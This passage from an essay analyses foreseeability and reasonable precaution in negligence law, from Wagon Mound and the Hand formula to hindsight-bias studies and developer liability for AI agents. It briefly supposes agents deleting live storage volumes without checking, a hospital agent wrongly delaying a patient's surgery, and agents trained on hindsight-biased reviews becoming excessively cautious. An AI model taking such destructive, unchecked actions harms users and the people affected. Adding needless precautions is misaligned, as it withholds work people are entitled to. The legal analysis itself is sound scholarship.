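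The majority gave examples of such evidence from earlier cases. In one, students had stolen keys from a dealership and returned days later for the cars, and the dealership knew that the thieves were probably young people who couldn't drive. In another, somebody had left a car running near bars just after closing time. The evidence against Rankin's Garage was mostly about thefts in the area. Based on one visit, the injured boy's father added that teenagers seemed to gather at a nearby shop.

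Justice Brown, dissenting, called foreseeability a low threshold that claimants usually pass easily. He thought it unrealistic to say that the garage should have foreseen theft but not theft by a minor, because minors are no less likely than anyone else to steal a car. He also relied on testimony from the owner, James Rankin, that he wanted to keep thieves from getting hurt. But when a lawyer first asked Rankin about such injuries, he answered, "How would they get hurt?", and the majority dismissed his later testimony as hindsight.

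Justice Brown seems to have the stronger argument about the facts, since even a sober adult might drive a stolen car badly while trying to get away. But the majority was also concerned about the scope of liability. If theft alone made injury foreseeable, anyone who left keys in an unlocked car could have to pay for a crash miles away.

### A low bar or a strict one

These decisions follow two broad approaches. Under *Wagon Mound (No 2)* and *Shirt*, nearly any real risk is foreseeable, and the court then weighs the risk against the burden of avoiding it. Lord Porter in *Bolton* and the majority in *Rankin* required more for a risk to be foreseeable, and a claim that doesn't meet their test fails before the court weighs precautions. The New South Wales statute is closer to the first approach.

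The comparison is inexact, because the Canadian judges were deciding whether the garage owed any duty and the Australian judges were deciding whether a defendant had breached one. The difference between the tests can still change the result. A thief crashing a stolen car is hardly far-fetched, so under the low bar the judges would next have considered the precaution of locking the car, which takes a few seconds.

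Neither approach sets a numerical threshold. Lord Porter's "sufficient" probability and the Canadian requirement of more than "mere possibility" could mean 1% or one in 10,000. Chief Justice Gleeson wrote in *Fahy* that reasonableness cannot be calculated exactly, and that judges often have to weigh things that cannot be measured in a common unit.

In the storage example, a 0.5% chance that a volume holds live data is clearly real, so it passes the low bar. It is less obvious whether it passes the strict bar. A reasonable person might not anticipate a loss when deleting one volume, but should anticipate about 25 losses when deleting 5,000. An agent that applied the strict bar to each volume separately could therefore skip a $1 check that it ought to make. The low bar avoids this mistake but requires the agent to consider many more hazards. Callinan and Heydon's objection that people can't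 do this is weaker for software that can list a hundred hazards in seconds, although the agent still has to judge which are far-fetched.

### Duty, breach and proximate cause

Judges use foreseeability to decide duty, breach and proximate cause, which English law calls remoteness, but they ask about something different at each stage.

At the duty stage, courts ask whether the defendant should have had people like the claimant in mind. The best-known American case is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). Two railroad guards helped a man onto a moving train and knocked a package from his arms. It contained fireworks, which exploded, and scales at the other end of the platform fell on Helen Palsgraf. New York's highest court rejected her claim by four votes to three. Judge Cardozo reasoned that even if the guards were careless toward the man and his package, they had not wronged Palsgraf,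 because nothing about the package suggested danger to someone standing so far away.

Judge Andrews dissented, arguing that everyone owes care to the world at large. He would have asked, under proximate cause, whether Palsgraf's injury was too remote from the guards' carelessness, considering time, distance and common sense as well as foreseeability. The choice of stage also affects who decides, because in American trials the judge rules on duty and the jury usually decides breach and proximate cause.

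At the breach stage, judges ask whether the conduct created a foreseeable risk that called for more care. *Bolton*, *Shirt* and *Dederer* belong here.

Proximate cause concerns the harm that actually followed. Under the rule in the English case *Re Polemis* (1921), a careless person had to pay for every direct consequence, even one that nobody could have foreseen. Dock workers in that case let a board fall into a ship's hold, where it struck a spark that ignited petrol vapor, and the fire destroyed the ship. Some damage from a falling board was foreseeable, but the fire was not.

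The Privy Council rejected this rule in *Wagon Mound (No 1)*, where the spilled oil had also clogged the wharf owner's slipways. That damage was minor, and the owner claimed nothing for it, but under *Polemis* it could have made the ship's operator liable for the whole fire. Viscount Simonds thought it unjust that a slight fault causing trivial foreseeable damage should make somebody pay for a disaster.

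To support this, he gave an example in which B's carelessness causes the same unforeseeable damage to A and to C, and also causes A some foreseeable damage. Under *Polemis*, B would have to pay A for the unforeseeable damage but would owe C nothing for the same loss. He also thought that asking which consequences were "direct" only drew lawyers into endless disputes about causation. He remarked that "after the event even a fool is wise", and held that a defendant should pay only for damage of a kind that a reasonable person should have foreseen.

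The Third Restatement of Torts reaches a similar result with a different test. Under section 29, a person is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. In one of its illustrations, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it on her toe and breaks the toe. Handing a child a loaded gun is careless because the gun may go off, so the hunter is not liable for the broken toe.

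The same reasoning applies to agents. Suppose an agent deletes a storage volume without checking it, the deletion sets off an alarm, and a technician running to the server room trips and breaks a wrist. The agent should have checked because the deletion might destroy data, so the loss of data falls within the scope of the risk. The broken wrist falls outside it because the risk of such an injury was not a reason to check.

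The Restatement also advises judges not to rely on the foreseeability of harm in a particular case when they decide whether a duty exists. It says they should make exceptions to the general duty of care only for whole categories of cases, for openly stated reasons of principle or policy, and consider the details of an accident under breach and scope of risk. The majority in *Rankin* instead examined the evidence about one garage to decide whether there was a duty. Justice Brown was closer to the Restatement, since he wanted to define duties in general terms and consider the exact course of events under remoteness.

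### How precisely must anyone foresee the harm?

Most accidents are foreseeable if described vaguely enough, but enough added detail makes any accident unforeseeable. It is predictable that people sometimes get hurt at railroad stations, but nobody could have predicted that those guards would dislodge that package at that moment. Two cases from 1963 show how much can depend on the choice of description.

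In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a Scottish case that reached the House of Lords, post office workers left an open manhole unattended under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went into the tent, a lamp fell into the hole, and an explosion burned one of them badly. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but the judges decided for the boy because a child playing with a lamp might well have been burned in a more ordinary way.

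Nine months later, the England and Wales Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963). Turner's factory heated metal parts in baths of molten sodium cyanide at 800 degrees Celsius. Somebody accidentally knocked an asbestos cement cover into one of the baths. Nobody thought this dangerous, and two men moved closer to see what had happened. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned several people, including Doughty, who had come to deliver a message. The industry had used such covers for 20 years, and only later experiments showed that above 500 degrees they release water, which turns to steam and throws the liquid out.

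The trial judge had decided for Doughty, reasoning that some substances were known to explode in such heat, so the company had to take "every possible precaution" against dropping in anything that could explode. This comes close to possibilistic caution, and Lord Justice Diplock rejected it. Under the trial judge's rule, the company would have used the bath at its own peril however carefully it checked each object beforehand, because the bath's whole purpose was to have things put in it.

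On appeal, Doughty's lawyer argued that a falling cover could foreseeably splash somebody, and that the eruption was only a larger splash that caused the same kind of injury. Lord Pearce called this description unrealistic because nobody had suspected the chemical change that caused the eruption, whereas the lamp in *Hughes* was a known danger. The table shows how the result in these and two earlier cases depended on how the accident was described.

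| Case | Broad description, foreseeable | Narrow description, not foreseeable | Description the judges used |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wagon Mound (No 1)* | Damage to the wharf from spilled oil | Damage by fire | Narrow |
| *Hughes* | Burns from a lamp | Burns from a paraffin explosion | Broad |
| *Doughty* | Burns from liquid leaving the bath | Burns from a chemical eruption | Narrow |
| *Rankin* | Harm caused by the theft of a car | Physical injury from the theft | Narrow |

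How a court describes a risk can also change how probable it seems. In *Dederer*, the Court of Appeal had stressed how often people jumped and dived from the bridge. Justice Gummow replied that the relevant event was hitting the bottom, which had apparently never injured anyone before. In *Fahy*, by contrast, the state proposed a narrower question, whether an officer might suffer psychiatric injury because a partner left her without support while she helped a doctor. Justices Gummow and Hayne asked instead about the risk of psychiatric injury from police work in general.

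Probability thresholds have the same problem, but negligence law offers some guidance because its scope-of-risk rule ties the description of the harm to the reason for the precaution. An agent should check a volume to avoid destroying anything valuable, so it doesn't matter whether the lost data is payroll records or email, or which faulty script mislabeled the volume.

Lord Justice Diplock used similar reasoning in *Doughty*. The company had to prevent splashes because they could burn anyone within about a foot of the bath. No splash touched Doughty, so the company had not breached any duty of care it owed him. In *Hughes*, the workers should have guarded the lamps because children might burn themselves, and a child did. This reasoning explains the two results better than comparing the size or violence of the accidents. But the result still depends on how one describes the purpose of the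 precaution. If the purpose of keeping covers out of the bath was to protect people in general from 800-degree liquid, Doughty should have won.

### Is the test too vague?

The majority in *Rankin* quoted the legal scholar David Owen's article *Figuring Foreseeability* (2009), which describes foreseeability as the "fundamental moral glue of tort". The idea is that it is unfair to blame people for harms they had no reason to contemplate. This explains why judges want a foreseeability test, but not how they should decide which harms count as reasonably foreseeable.

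Critics say that judges can therefore use the test to justify almost any result. *Rankin* is good evidence for this. The trial judge, three appeal judges and two Supreme Court judges found the boy's injury foreseeable, but seven Supreme Court judges did not. A lawyer who knew all the facts and precedents could not have predicted the outcome with much confidence. Judges can also describe the harm broadly if they think the defendant should pay, or narrowly if they don't. The Restatement's advice on duty partly reflects this concern, since a finding that harm was "unforeseeable" can hide a decision that a certain kind of defendant shouldn't have to pay.

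In the two *Wagon Mound* cases, the court found the same fire unforeseeable in 1961 and foreseeable in 1966 because it applied the same test to different facts. The facts differed because the parties had different reasons for presenting the evidence as they did. The wharf owner sued in the first case. Its own workers had been welding above the oil, and in New South Wales at that time a claimant's own carelessness defeated the whole claim. If the wharf owner had proved that the fire was foreseeable, it might have proved its workers careless too. The shipowners who sued in the second case did not have this problem.

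Evidence could also have changed the result in *Rankin*, because the majority said that a duty would have existed if the circumstances had pointed to dangerous driving. Lawyers can therefore use the test to work out what they need to prove, even when they can't use it to predict who will win.

Another reply is that the alternatives are no more precise. The "direct" consequences test caused at least as much confusion under *Polemis*, and a judge would still have to decide what is "significant enough in a practical sense". Some flexibility is also deliberate. Justice Gummow quoted an earlier judge's warning that turning decisions on particular facts into general rules would replace a flexible idea of negligence with "a number of rigid and particular criteria".

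Cases in the highest courts also make disagreement seem more common than it is, because parties rarely spend years appealing an obvious point. Justice Brown noted that foreseeability is usually plain. The loss of data at PocketOS, for example, was easy to foresee. It would be harder to say whether the agent should also have foreseen that a customer without a booking would accept a lift from a stranger and get hurt in a crash.

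## How much precaution does a foreseeable risk require?

A court that finds a harm foreseeable still has to decide what the defendant should have done about it, and the answer to that second question determined the outcome in both *Fahy* and *Dederer*. An agent that realizes a storage volume might hold live data faces a similar decision. It can check the volume, ask the owner or go ahead, and foreseeability alone doesn't determine which it should do.

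### The Hand formula

The best-known American method for deciding how much precaution a risk requires comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that sank in New York Harbor. As Jaeger recounts in *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (2025), one issue was whether the owner was at fault for leaving the barge without a bargee, the worker who looks after it. A bargee could have called for help from nearby boats, which could have beached the barge safely and prevented many of the losses.

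Earlier decisions conflicted on whether an owner could leave a barge unattended, so Judge Learned Hand proposed a general test. He considered the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

The harbor was crowded, and boats were constantly moving the barges moored there. The court therefore thought it fair to require a bargee on board during daylight working hours, unless he had an excuse for being away.

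P in this formula is the amount by which leaving out the precaution raises the probability of harm, which can be much smaller than the total probability. Suppose a precaution costs $50 and lowers the chance of a $10,000 loss from 3% to 2.9%. The expected loss without the precaution is $300, but the precaution removes only $10 of it, so it isn't worth $50. In general, if a precaution lowers the probability of a loss L from p₀ to p₁, an actor should take it when B < (p₀ − p₁) × L.

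Courts rarely have the figures for this calculation. One exception is a 1988 case in which a company called Zapata sued its bank over forged checks. The bank examined the signatures on only a small random sample of checks, and Zapata argued that the bank should have examined them all. Examining them all would have cost about $125,000 more per year and caught few additional forgeries, if any. Zapata called the bank's savings irrelevant, but the court disagreed and the bank won.

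Section 3 of the Third Restatement lists the same three factors as Hand did, and Jaeger describes the section as largely adopting his formula. But it presents them as "primary factors to consider" and doesn't require courts to multiply them.

American law students learn the formula in their first year, but jurors usually get only a brief instruction about reasonable care. The legal scholar Steven Hetcher objects that the formula seems to have played almost no role in the countless jury decisions that define the standard. The formula's supporters reply that jurors weigh the same factors intuitively, even without numbers.

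### The forty storage volumes

In the invented storage example, checking a volume lowers the chance of destroying live data from 0.5% to 0.02%, which reduces the expected loss by (0.005 − 0.0002) × $20,000 = $96. The check costs $1, so the formula requires the agent to make it. The remaining expected loss is 0.0002 × $20,000 = $4. Asking the owner would remove that loss but costs $15, so the agent may delete the volume without asking.

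| Course of action | Cost of precautions, per volume | Expected loss, per volume | Total, per volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete straight away | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Check, then delete | $1 | $4 | $5 |
| Ask the owner, then delete | $15 | $0 | $15 |
| Check, ask the owner, then delete | $16 | $0 | $16 |

If asking were the only precaution, the agent would have to ask, because spending $15 would remove an expected loss of $100. Asking is unnecessary only because a $1 check provides nearly the same protection. An agent that compared each precaution only with doing nothing would therefore spend too much.

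The formula also applies to deciding whether to act at all. Suppose the agent could not check a volume or ask about it, and deleting the volume would save the company $60 in storage fees. The agent should leave the volume alone, because deleting it would create an expected loss of $100.

How much precaution is worthwhile depends on the size of the possible loss. Once the agent has checked a volume, asking the owner is worthwhile if losing the data would cost more than $75,000, because 0.0002 × $75,000 = $15, the cost of asking. For a $2 million database, the expected loss after the check is $400, so the agent clearly should ask. If the data is worth less than about $208, even the $1 check isn't worthwhile.

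These results assume that owners always answer correctly. Anthropic's testers rejected a dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. If tired owners caught mistakes at that rate, asking them after the check would be worth about 54 cents per volume and would make sense only for losses above about $550,000.

The formula also treats a 0.5% chance of losing all forty volumes at once as no worse than forty separate 0.5% chances of losing one, because the expected loss is the same. It gives no extra weight to disasters, so if losing everything at once would bankrupt the company, the agent has to include the harm from bankruptcy in L.

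### Saving money by putting other people at risk

On the economic reading of negligence, the formula applies literally. Everyone's costs and benefits go into the same sum, regardless of who pays for the precaution or who suffers the harm. On this reading, nobody should spend $500 to spare another person an expected loss of $499, or to spare 499 people a loss of $1 each.

This seems natural in the storage example because the same company pays for the precautions and bears the losses. But if the volumes belong to the company's customers, the company saves money by skipping a precaution and the customers bear the risk.

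Kantian theorists of negligence object to this kind of trade. They start from Immanuel Kant's idea that people are free and equal, so nobody may use another person merely as a means. The legal scholars Ernest Weinrib and Richard Wright conclude that it is unreasonable to impose a significant risk on people who haven't accepted it, however much one gains from it. The significance of a risk depends on P and L, or mainly on P in some versions, and on the strictest view B is irrelevant.

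In *Bolton v Stone*, Lord Reid thought it right to consider how likely a cricket ball was to hit somebody and how serious the injury would be, but not how difficult it would be to prevent the injury. In his view, a club that couldn't play on a ground without creating a substantial risk to others shouldn't play there at all. In *Wagon Mound (No 2)*, he let the burden of prevention count when a risk was real but small, which Weinrib regards as a mistake.

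The economic and Kantian readings give different results in two kinds of case. Suppose an agent's action has a 10% chance of destroying a customer's $1,000 archive, and preventing this would cost $150. The expected loss is $100, less than the cost of prevention, so the economic reading allows the agent to go ahead. A strict Kantian would probably call a 10% risk significant and require the precaution or forbid the action. Now suppose an action has a one-in-100,000 chance of destroying $500,000 worth of data, and preventing this would cost $1. The expected loss is $5, so the economic reading requires the precaution, while a strict Kantian might consider the risk insignificant and require no precaution.

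In the first case, the economic reading is hard to defend to the customer. If the agent's omission wasn't negligent, a customer who loses the archive can't recover anything in negligence, even though the company kept the $150. The Kantian reading also has some historical support. Gary Schwartz studied nineteenth-century decisions in New Hampshire and California and found none in which monetary cost alone excused a defendant for omitting a safety precaution.

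The strict Kantian reading also has problems. None of its defenders has put a number on "significant", and it sets no limit on what an actor may have to spend to avoid a significant risk. A softer version excuses an actor from taking a precaution only if the precaution would cost far more than the harm it prevents. The industrial rule of keeping risks "as low as reasonably practicable" is similar.

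How much precaution an agent should take therefore depends on who bears the risk. If the user would both pay for a precaution and suffer the loss, the plain formula is a reasonable guide to what the user would want. When an agent endangers strangers to save its user money, there is a good case for giving their losses more weight than the user's costs.

### Is the formula a probability threshold in disguise?

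Dividing both sides of the Hand formula by L gives P > B/L, which looks like a probability threshold. For a $20,000 loss, the threshold is 0.005% for the $1 check and 0.075% for the $15 question. A deployer could calculate these thresholds in advance, and an agent would follow the formula exactly if it took each precaution that reduced the probability of the loss by more than that precaution's threshold.

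The strict Kantian reading is even closer to a probability threshold, because its cutoff doesn't depend on the burden of precautions. The version that considers mainly the probability of harm is nearly identical to a probability threshold, except that nobody has stated what the threshold is.

But unlike a fixed probability threshold *t*, the formula's thresholds have a justification, and they fall whenever somebody invents a cheaper precaution. If a new tool could confirm ownership for one cent, the agent would have to use it even for the 0.02% risk that remains after the check.

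The formula also avoids two problems with adding up risks. Splitting "live data" into narrower kinds doesn't change whether the check is justified, as long as the agent counts every loss that the check would prevent. The number of volumes considered doesn't change this either. Checking one volume costs $1 and removes an expected loss of $96, while checking all forty costs $40 and removes an expected loss of $3,840.

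The suspicion of a hidden probability threshold is more justified at the earlier step, where a reasonable actor dismisses far-fetched risks, because it is hard to call a risk far-fetched without some idea of its probability. The formula needs that step, since otherwise anybody could control an agent by emailing it a threat of a large enough loss (L). However, under *Wagon Mound (No 2)* and *Shirt* this step excludes very little, and the burden of precautions decides most cases.

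### How people actually judge reasonableness

Jaeger ran five experiments to test whether ordinary people's judgments of negligence match the formula. Each of the 1,046 participants, all American adults, read about one accident. The description stated what a precaution would have cost, how much it would have lowered the probability of harm, and how large the loss would be. Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that the defendant was negligent, from 1 to 8.

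In every experiment, the cheap precaution cost less than the smallest possible expected loss, and the expensive one cost more than the largest. Someone who followed the formula would therefore base their ratings only on the precaution's cost. If the probability or severity of harm also changed the ratings, people were giving that factor more weight than the formula does.

In the first experiment, a farmer chose a cheaper farming method that could cause a landslide onto a neighbor's barn. The safer method cost $6 or $100,000 more, the chance of a landslide was 0.2% or 20%, and the barn was worth $4,000 or $400,000. In the second experiment, a man built a cricket field without netting, and a ball injured somebody in the park next door. Netting cost $4 or $14,400, the chance of an injury over three years was 1% or 40%, and the injury would cost $600 or $24,000. The third experiment used the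 same cricket case with a company as the defendant.

The fourth study used the farmers again and varied cost and probability by the same factor of 100. The safer method cost either $90 or $9,000 more, and the chance of a landslide was either 0.6% or 60%. The fifth study was the same but included the completed arithmetic and a statement of which method cost-benefit analysis favored. The table shows the average ratings.

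| Experiment | Cheap / expensive precaution | Likely / unlikely harm | Severe / mild harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Farmer | 5.95 / 4.35 | 5.63 / 4.67 | No clear difference |
| 2. Cricket, individual | 7.00 / 6.17 | 6.82 / 6.35 | 6.96 / 6.21 |
| 3. Cricket, company | No clear difference | 7.16 / 6.47 | No clear difference |
| 4. Farmer, new figures | 5.51 / 4.72 | 5.82 / 4.41 | No separate test |
| 5. Farmer, arithmetic done | 6.26 / 4.95 | 6.07 / 5.13 | No separate test |

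The cost of the precaution mattered in four of the five experiments, so the formula seems to capture part of how people think. But probability had an additional effect in all five. In the first experiment, 44% of participants found the farmer negligent for not spending $100,000 to avoid a 20% chance of losing a $4,000 barn, an expected loss of $800.

In the fifth experiment, probability still mattered when Jaeger had done the arithmetic for people, so they probably weren't just trying to avoid it. The average rating fell below the midpoint only when the precaution was expensive and the harm was unlikely. This resembles Lord Reid's later view that the difficulty of a precaution can excuse an actor from preventing a small risk but not a substantial one.

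Jaeger interprets the extra weight on probability as support for the Kantian reading, but also gives a psychological explanation. Most people would rather take a 45% chance of losing $6,000 than a 90% chance of losing $3,000, although the expected losses are equal. People who dislike probable losses in their own lives may judge such losses more harshly in court, even if they hold no view about freedom and equality.

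Both theories also leave most of the variation in ratings unexplained, since the stated cost, probability and severity never accounted for more than 21% of it. When the individual's netting cost $14,400 and would have prevented an expected loss of only $6, 69% of participants still found him negligent, which neither theory predicts. This may be because the defendants knew about the risks and went ahead anyway, or because some participants thought that whoever causes an injury should pay for it.

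Custom probably matters too. In four earlier experiments reported in *The Empirical Reasonable Person*, Jaeger (2021) found that judgments consistently depended on how other people behave and never on whether a precaution was worth its cost. The later experiments left out information about custom, which may be why cost affected judgments in them.

In *How to make a reasonable person*, Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg asked participants which features of a defendant a reasonable person in the same situation would share. Participants mostly kept the features that other people had rated as normal. When they changed a feature, it was nearly always an action, usually one that was abnormal and under the defendant's control. If people judge AI agents in the same way, they may blame an agent for skipping a check only when others normally make that check, regardless of how burdensome the check is.

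### Judging after the accident

Everyone in Jaeger's five experiments on the formula knew that the accident had happened. Courts nearly always know this too, and that knowledge can distort their view of what a reasonable person would have done. This is because of hindsight bias, as people tend to judge an event more predictable once they know it happened.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested the effect of hindsight on judgments of negligence with 76 Stanford students. In their scenario, the city of Duluth had to decide whether to employ an operator for its drawbridge through the winter, who could raise the bridge if ice or loose boats got stuck under it and threatened to cause a flood. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cause $1 million in damage, so under the Hand formula the city should hire the operator if the annual chance of a preventable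 flood was above 10%. Kamin and Rachlinski told the students this cutoff.

One group heard the evidence at a planning hearing, before anyone knew whether there would be a flood. In this group, 24% (6 of 25) thought the city should hire an operator. Two other groups heard almost the same evidence at a trial, after the city had decided against an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. In these groups, 57% (29 of 51) found the city liable. They also gave higher estimates of the flood's likelihood than the first group did.

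The judge in the mock trial told the students to use the probability as it stood when the city made its decision. The judge also warned one trial group about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways events could have turned out. This made almost no difference. In that group, 56% found the city liable, compared with 58% in the other trial group.

It can be rational to revise a probability after an accident. If a bridge floods in its first winter, that is some evidence that floods there are more common than people thought. But the city didn't have this evidence when it made its decision, and the legal standard is what a reasonable person would have done without it. The evidence the city did have suggested a fairly low risk. The river had reached dangerous levels in only five of the previous 60 years, or about 8%, and had never risen as high as the new bridge.

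The experiment is limited because its participants were students who decided alone, without instructions on the burden of proof. A trial may also encourage people to look for someone to blame in a way that a planning hearing does not. Many students seem to have chosen probabilities just above or below the 10% cutoff, so some may have decided on liability first and picked a number to match.

Outcomes can also change people's judgments of reasonableness without changing their estimates of probability. In *Reasonableness on the Clapham Omnibus* (Kneer, 2022), participants read about a doctor considering a drug with a 3% chance of causing liver damage. They rated how reasonable it was to prescribe the drug, learned what happened to the patient, and rated it again. On a seven-point scale, the average rating fell from 5.48 to 4.51 when the drug harmed the patient and rose from 5.45 to 5.98 when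 it worked. These averages include only the 125 people who still gave the probability of harm as 3% afterward, so a changed estimate can't explain the difference.

In another of Kneer's experiments, a businessman had the security systems on his cargo ships serviced every six months. Participants rated this choice 5.43 on average before they knew the outcome, but 4.09 after learning that a system had failed and a ship had sunk and spilled its oil. Rating the choice first without knowing the outcome did not prevent the outcome from influencing their second rating.

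Kneer concludes that these people weren't making a mistake by their own standards. He argues that in ordinary language, whether a decision was reasonable depends partly on how it turned out. If he is right, jurors and judges mean different things by "reasonable".

Kneer and Skoczeń's *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (2022) treats the effect of outcomes on judgments of negligence as a bias. Their ten experiments had 2,043 participants. In one case, a strawberry farmer spent her flood protection budget on new kitchens for her workers. People who read that a flood had killed a worker and two children judged her more negligent than people who read that the river had stayed low. But when participants saw both versions side by side, about 80% gave them the same negligence rating, which suggests that most people don't think the outcome should matter.

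The side-by-side test seems to be better evidence of what people think the word means, because a strong bias could also explain why Kneer's participants changed their ratings after hearing the outcome. The questions also differed. Kneer asked whether a decision was reasonable, whereas Kneer and Skoczeń asked whether the farmer should have been aware of a substantial risk, which depends more directly on probability. When Kneer and Skoczeń added an expert who put the chance of a flood at 5%, the difference in negligence ratings shrank and was no longer statistically significant, although people still blamed the unlucky farmer more.

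Legal training doesn't seem to remove hindsight bias. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarizes a 2016 experiment by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan, in which 84 German judges read about a criminal case either with or without its outcome. Judges who knew the outcome considered the harm more foreseeable and so found negligence more often. The judges were mostly early in their careers, with one to eight years of experience, so the experiment doesn't show how senior judges would decide.

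Judges who knew the outcome considered the particular harm that had occurred more foreseeable than judges who did not, but the two groups did not clearly differ on how foreseeable harm was in general. Courts may therefore be most vulnerable to hindsight when they describe an accident in detail. Oeberst and Goeckenjan caution that the two groups may have understood the general question differently, because judges who knew the outcome probably had that harm in mind.

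Kamin and Rachlinski warn that people who expect to be judged in hindsight will spend more on precautions than the risks justify. An AI agent could also learn to take excessive precautions if its developer trains it on reviewers' verdicts about past accidents, unless the reviewers judge its decisions without knowing the outcomes.

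## Whose foresight counts when an AI agent causes harm?

The students who judged the Duluth drawbridge case knew what kind of accident the city should have considered, because ice and loose boats cause floods in familiar ways. An AI agent, however, may cause harm in a way that nobody described beforehand. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) imagines a hospital whose agent schedules operations. The agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. The developer could argue that the mistake came from an unusual interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, which no reasonable developer would have anticipated. The hospital could reply that it understood the agent even less than the developer did. If a court accepts both arguments, the patient's family recovers nothing in negligence from either.

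### Errors that users can't foresee

Selbst (2020) argues in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* that AI will regularly leave injured people without compensation. He mainly discusses tools that advise people, such as software that recommends a treatment to a doctor, rather than agents. These tools often look for patterns that people can't recognize. If a tool recommends sending a patient home and the doctor can't see why, the tool may be wrong or may have detected something the doctor missed.

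Selbst connects this problem to the reason for the foreseeability test. People's limited minds can't account for every effect of their actions, so the law doesn't hold them responsible for every effect. But a tool that is valuable because it exceeds those limits will, almost by definition, make errors that its users can't foresee. Negligence law can handle an occasional unforeseeable accident, but in Selbst's view it stops working when unforeseeable errors are the norm.

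An invented example shows how this could happen even if AI makes medicine safer. Suppose doctors wrongly send home ten of every 1,000 patients, five of them through carelessness. With the tool, doctors wrongly send home only four, none through carelessness, because they have no reason to doubt the recommendation. Six fewer patients get hurt, but the number who could win a negligence claim against a doctor falls from five to zero.

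The user of an agent may have even less chance to catch an error, because the agent acts without waiting for approval of each step. Selbst's argument is weaker when the defendant is a developer, who can see failures across millions of tasks. But Selbst doesn't want to shift all the responsibility to manufacturers, because professionals could then escape their own duty of care by buying more advanced software.

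### The kind of harm or the exact route

Negligence law already has a partial answer to the developer's argument. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, illustrates it with *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels*, a 1949 American case. A young man was cleaning a company's coin-operated machines with gasoline in a room with a lit gas heater. A rat with gasoline on its fur ran out of a machine, caught fire at the heater and ran back inside, and the machine exploded. Nobody could have foreseen what the rat did, but the court still held the company liable because an explosion is the kind of accident to expect when somebody uses gasoline near a flame. Rane applies the same reasoning to AI. Developers know that some models behave erratically, so erratic behavior is a foreseeable risk of deploying them, whatever form it takes.

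Two legal scholars reach similar conclusions, as Abungu summarizes them. In his proposal for proximate cause, Gabriel Weil would have courts hold AI developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm. Maarten Herbosch would allow liability if a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm, and he thinks negligence law needs only targeted refinements to deal with AI.

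Matthew van der Merwe and his co-authors are less confident because they consider it unclear how courts will decide which AI injuries are unforeseeable. Different judges could therefore reach different results about the same accident. *Hughes* and *Doughty* support this expectation, since the judges described the burns broadly in the first case and narrowly in the second. In the hospital case, the family would say it was obvious that an agent in charge of operating rooms might endanger a patient, while the developer would describe the particular interaction that caused the mistake.

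The family's description seems better for deciding what the developer should have done, because many useful precautions don't depend on exactly how the harm comes about. A developer can't predict which patient an agent will misjudge, but it can require a nurse to approve any change that delays urgent surgery. A cloud provider can likewise delay deletions without knowing why an agent might order a wrong one. In *United Novelty*, a safer cleaning fluid would have prevented the explosion whether a rat or something else carried the flame to the vapor.

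This reasoning also limits the developer's responsibility. Sometimes a harm could have been prevented only by a precaution that nobody would consider without knowing exactly how the harm would happen. In that case, a general expectation that something might go wrong is a poor reason to blame the developer for omitting the precaution.

### Is unpredictability the developer's choice?

Abungu argues that developers should not benefit from unpredictability they created. He borrows the idea of abstraction from a 2024 article by Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar. Engineers often define a component only by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them. For a coffee machine, the inputs are water and beans and the output is coffee, and the definition leaves out where the beans come from. Abungu calls decisions about what to leave out "abstraction choices".

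Abungu thinks the opacity and autonomy of AI agents reflect choices their developers made about what to prioritize. Developers adopted neural networks that perform well but are hard to interpret, and they trained agents by rewarding results instead of specifying how to handle every situation. They could have used simple decision trees or written rules, which people can inspect, but these are less accurate or harder to scale. Because developers made these choices, Abungu thinks courts should make foreseeability easier to prove.

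He considers three objections. The first is that some unpredictability may be inherent in the technology, and he replies that ignoring known risks is still a choice. The second is that companies spend heavily on making models easier to interpret, and he replies that they treat interpretability as secondary to performance. The third is that the whole industry uses the same methods, and he replies that an industry's custom can fall short of reasonable care.

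The first objection is stronger than Abungu allows. Nobody knows how to build a general-purpose agent out of simple decision trees, so a developer's only alternative was often to build no agent. Abungu accepts that the risks of these design choices are inseparable from the benefits. But a developer who can't make an agent predictable can still choose what access to give it, how to test it and how closely to watch it. Those choices are a better basis for finding fault than the decision to use a neural network.

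### A looser test for duty

Abungu focuses on the duty stage because a judge can end a case there, before a jury considers whether the developer was careful. American states handle this stage differently, so his proposal would change the law more in some states than in others. The table applies the proposal to the hospital case.

| How judges decide duty | Example | Hospital case now | Hospital case under the proposal |
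|---|---|---|---|
| They effectively presume that the harm was foreseeable | Oregon | The claim continues | No change |
| They presume a duty, but policy reasons can defeat it | Iowa, Nebraska | The developer might win by pointing to the social value of AI in healthcare | Only extraordinary reasons, such as national security, could defeat the duty |
| They examine the particular facts | New York | The developer might win by arguing that nobody could have predicted this scheduling error | The claim continues, because the injury falls into a category that always counts as foreseeable |

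The category in the last row is any personal injury that results from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of the developer's agent. Misalignment here means behavior that conflicts with what people intended. The family wouldn't have to trace the death to a particular design choice.

They would still have to prove that the developer was careless and that the carelessness was closely enough connected to the death. Abungu would keep the existing tests for breach and proximate cause, because jurors can already consider how the developer tested the agent and how the hospital used it. He limits the proposal to personal injury claims against developers of agents that carry out several steps of a task with little or no oversight. The proposal would not have helped PocketOS, whose losses were financial.

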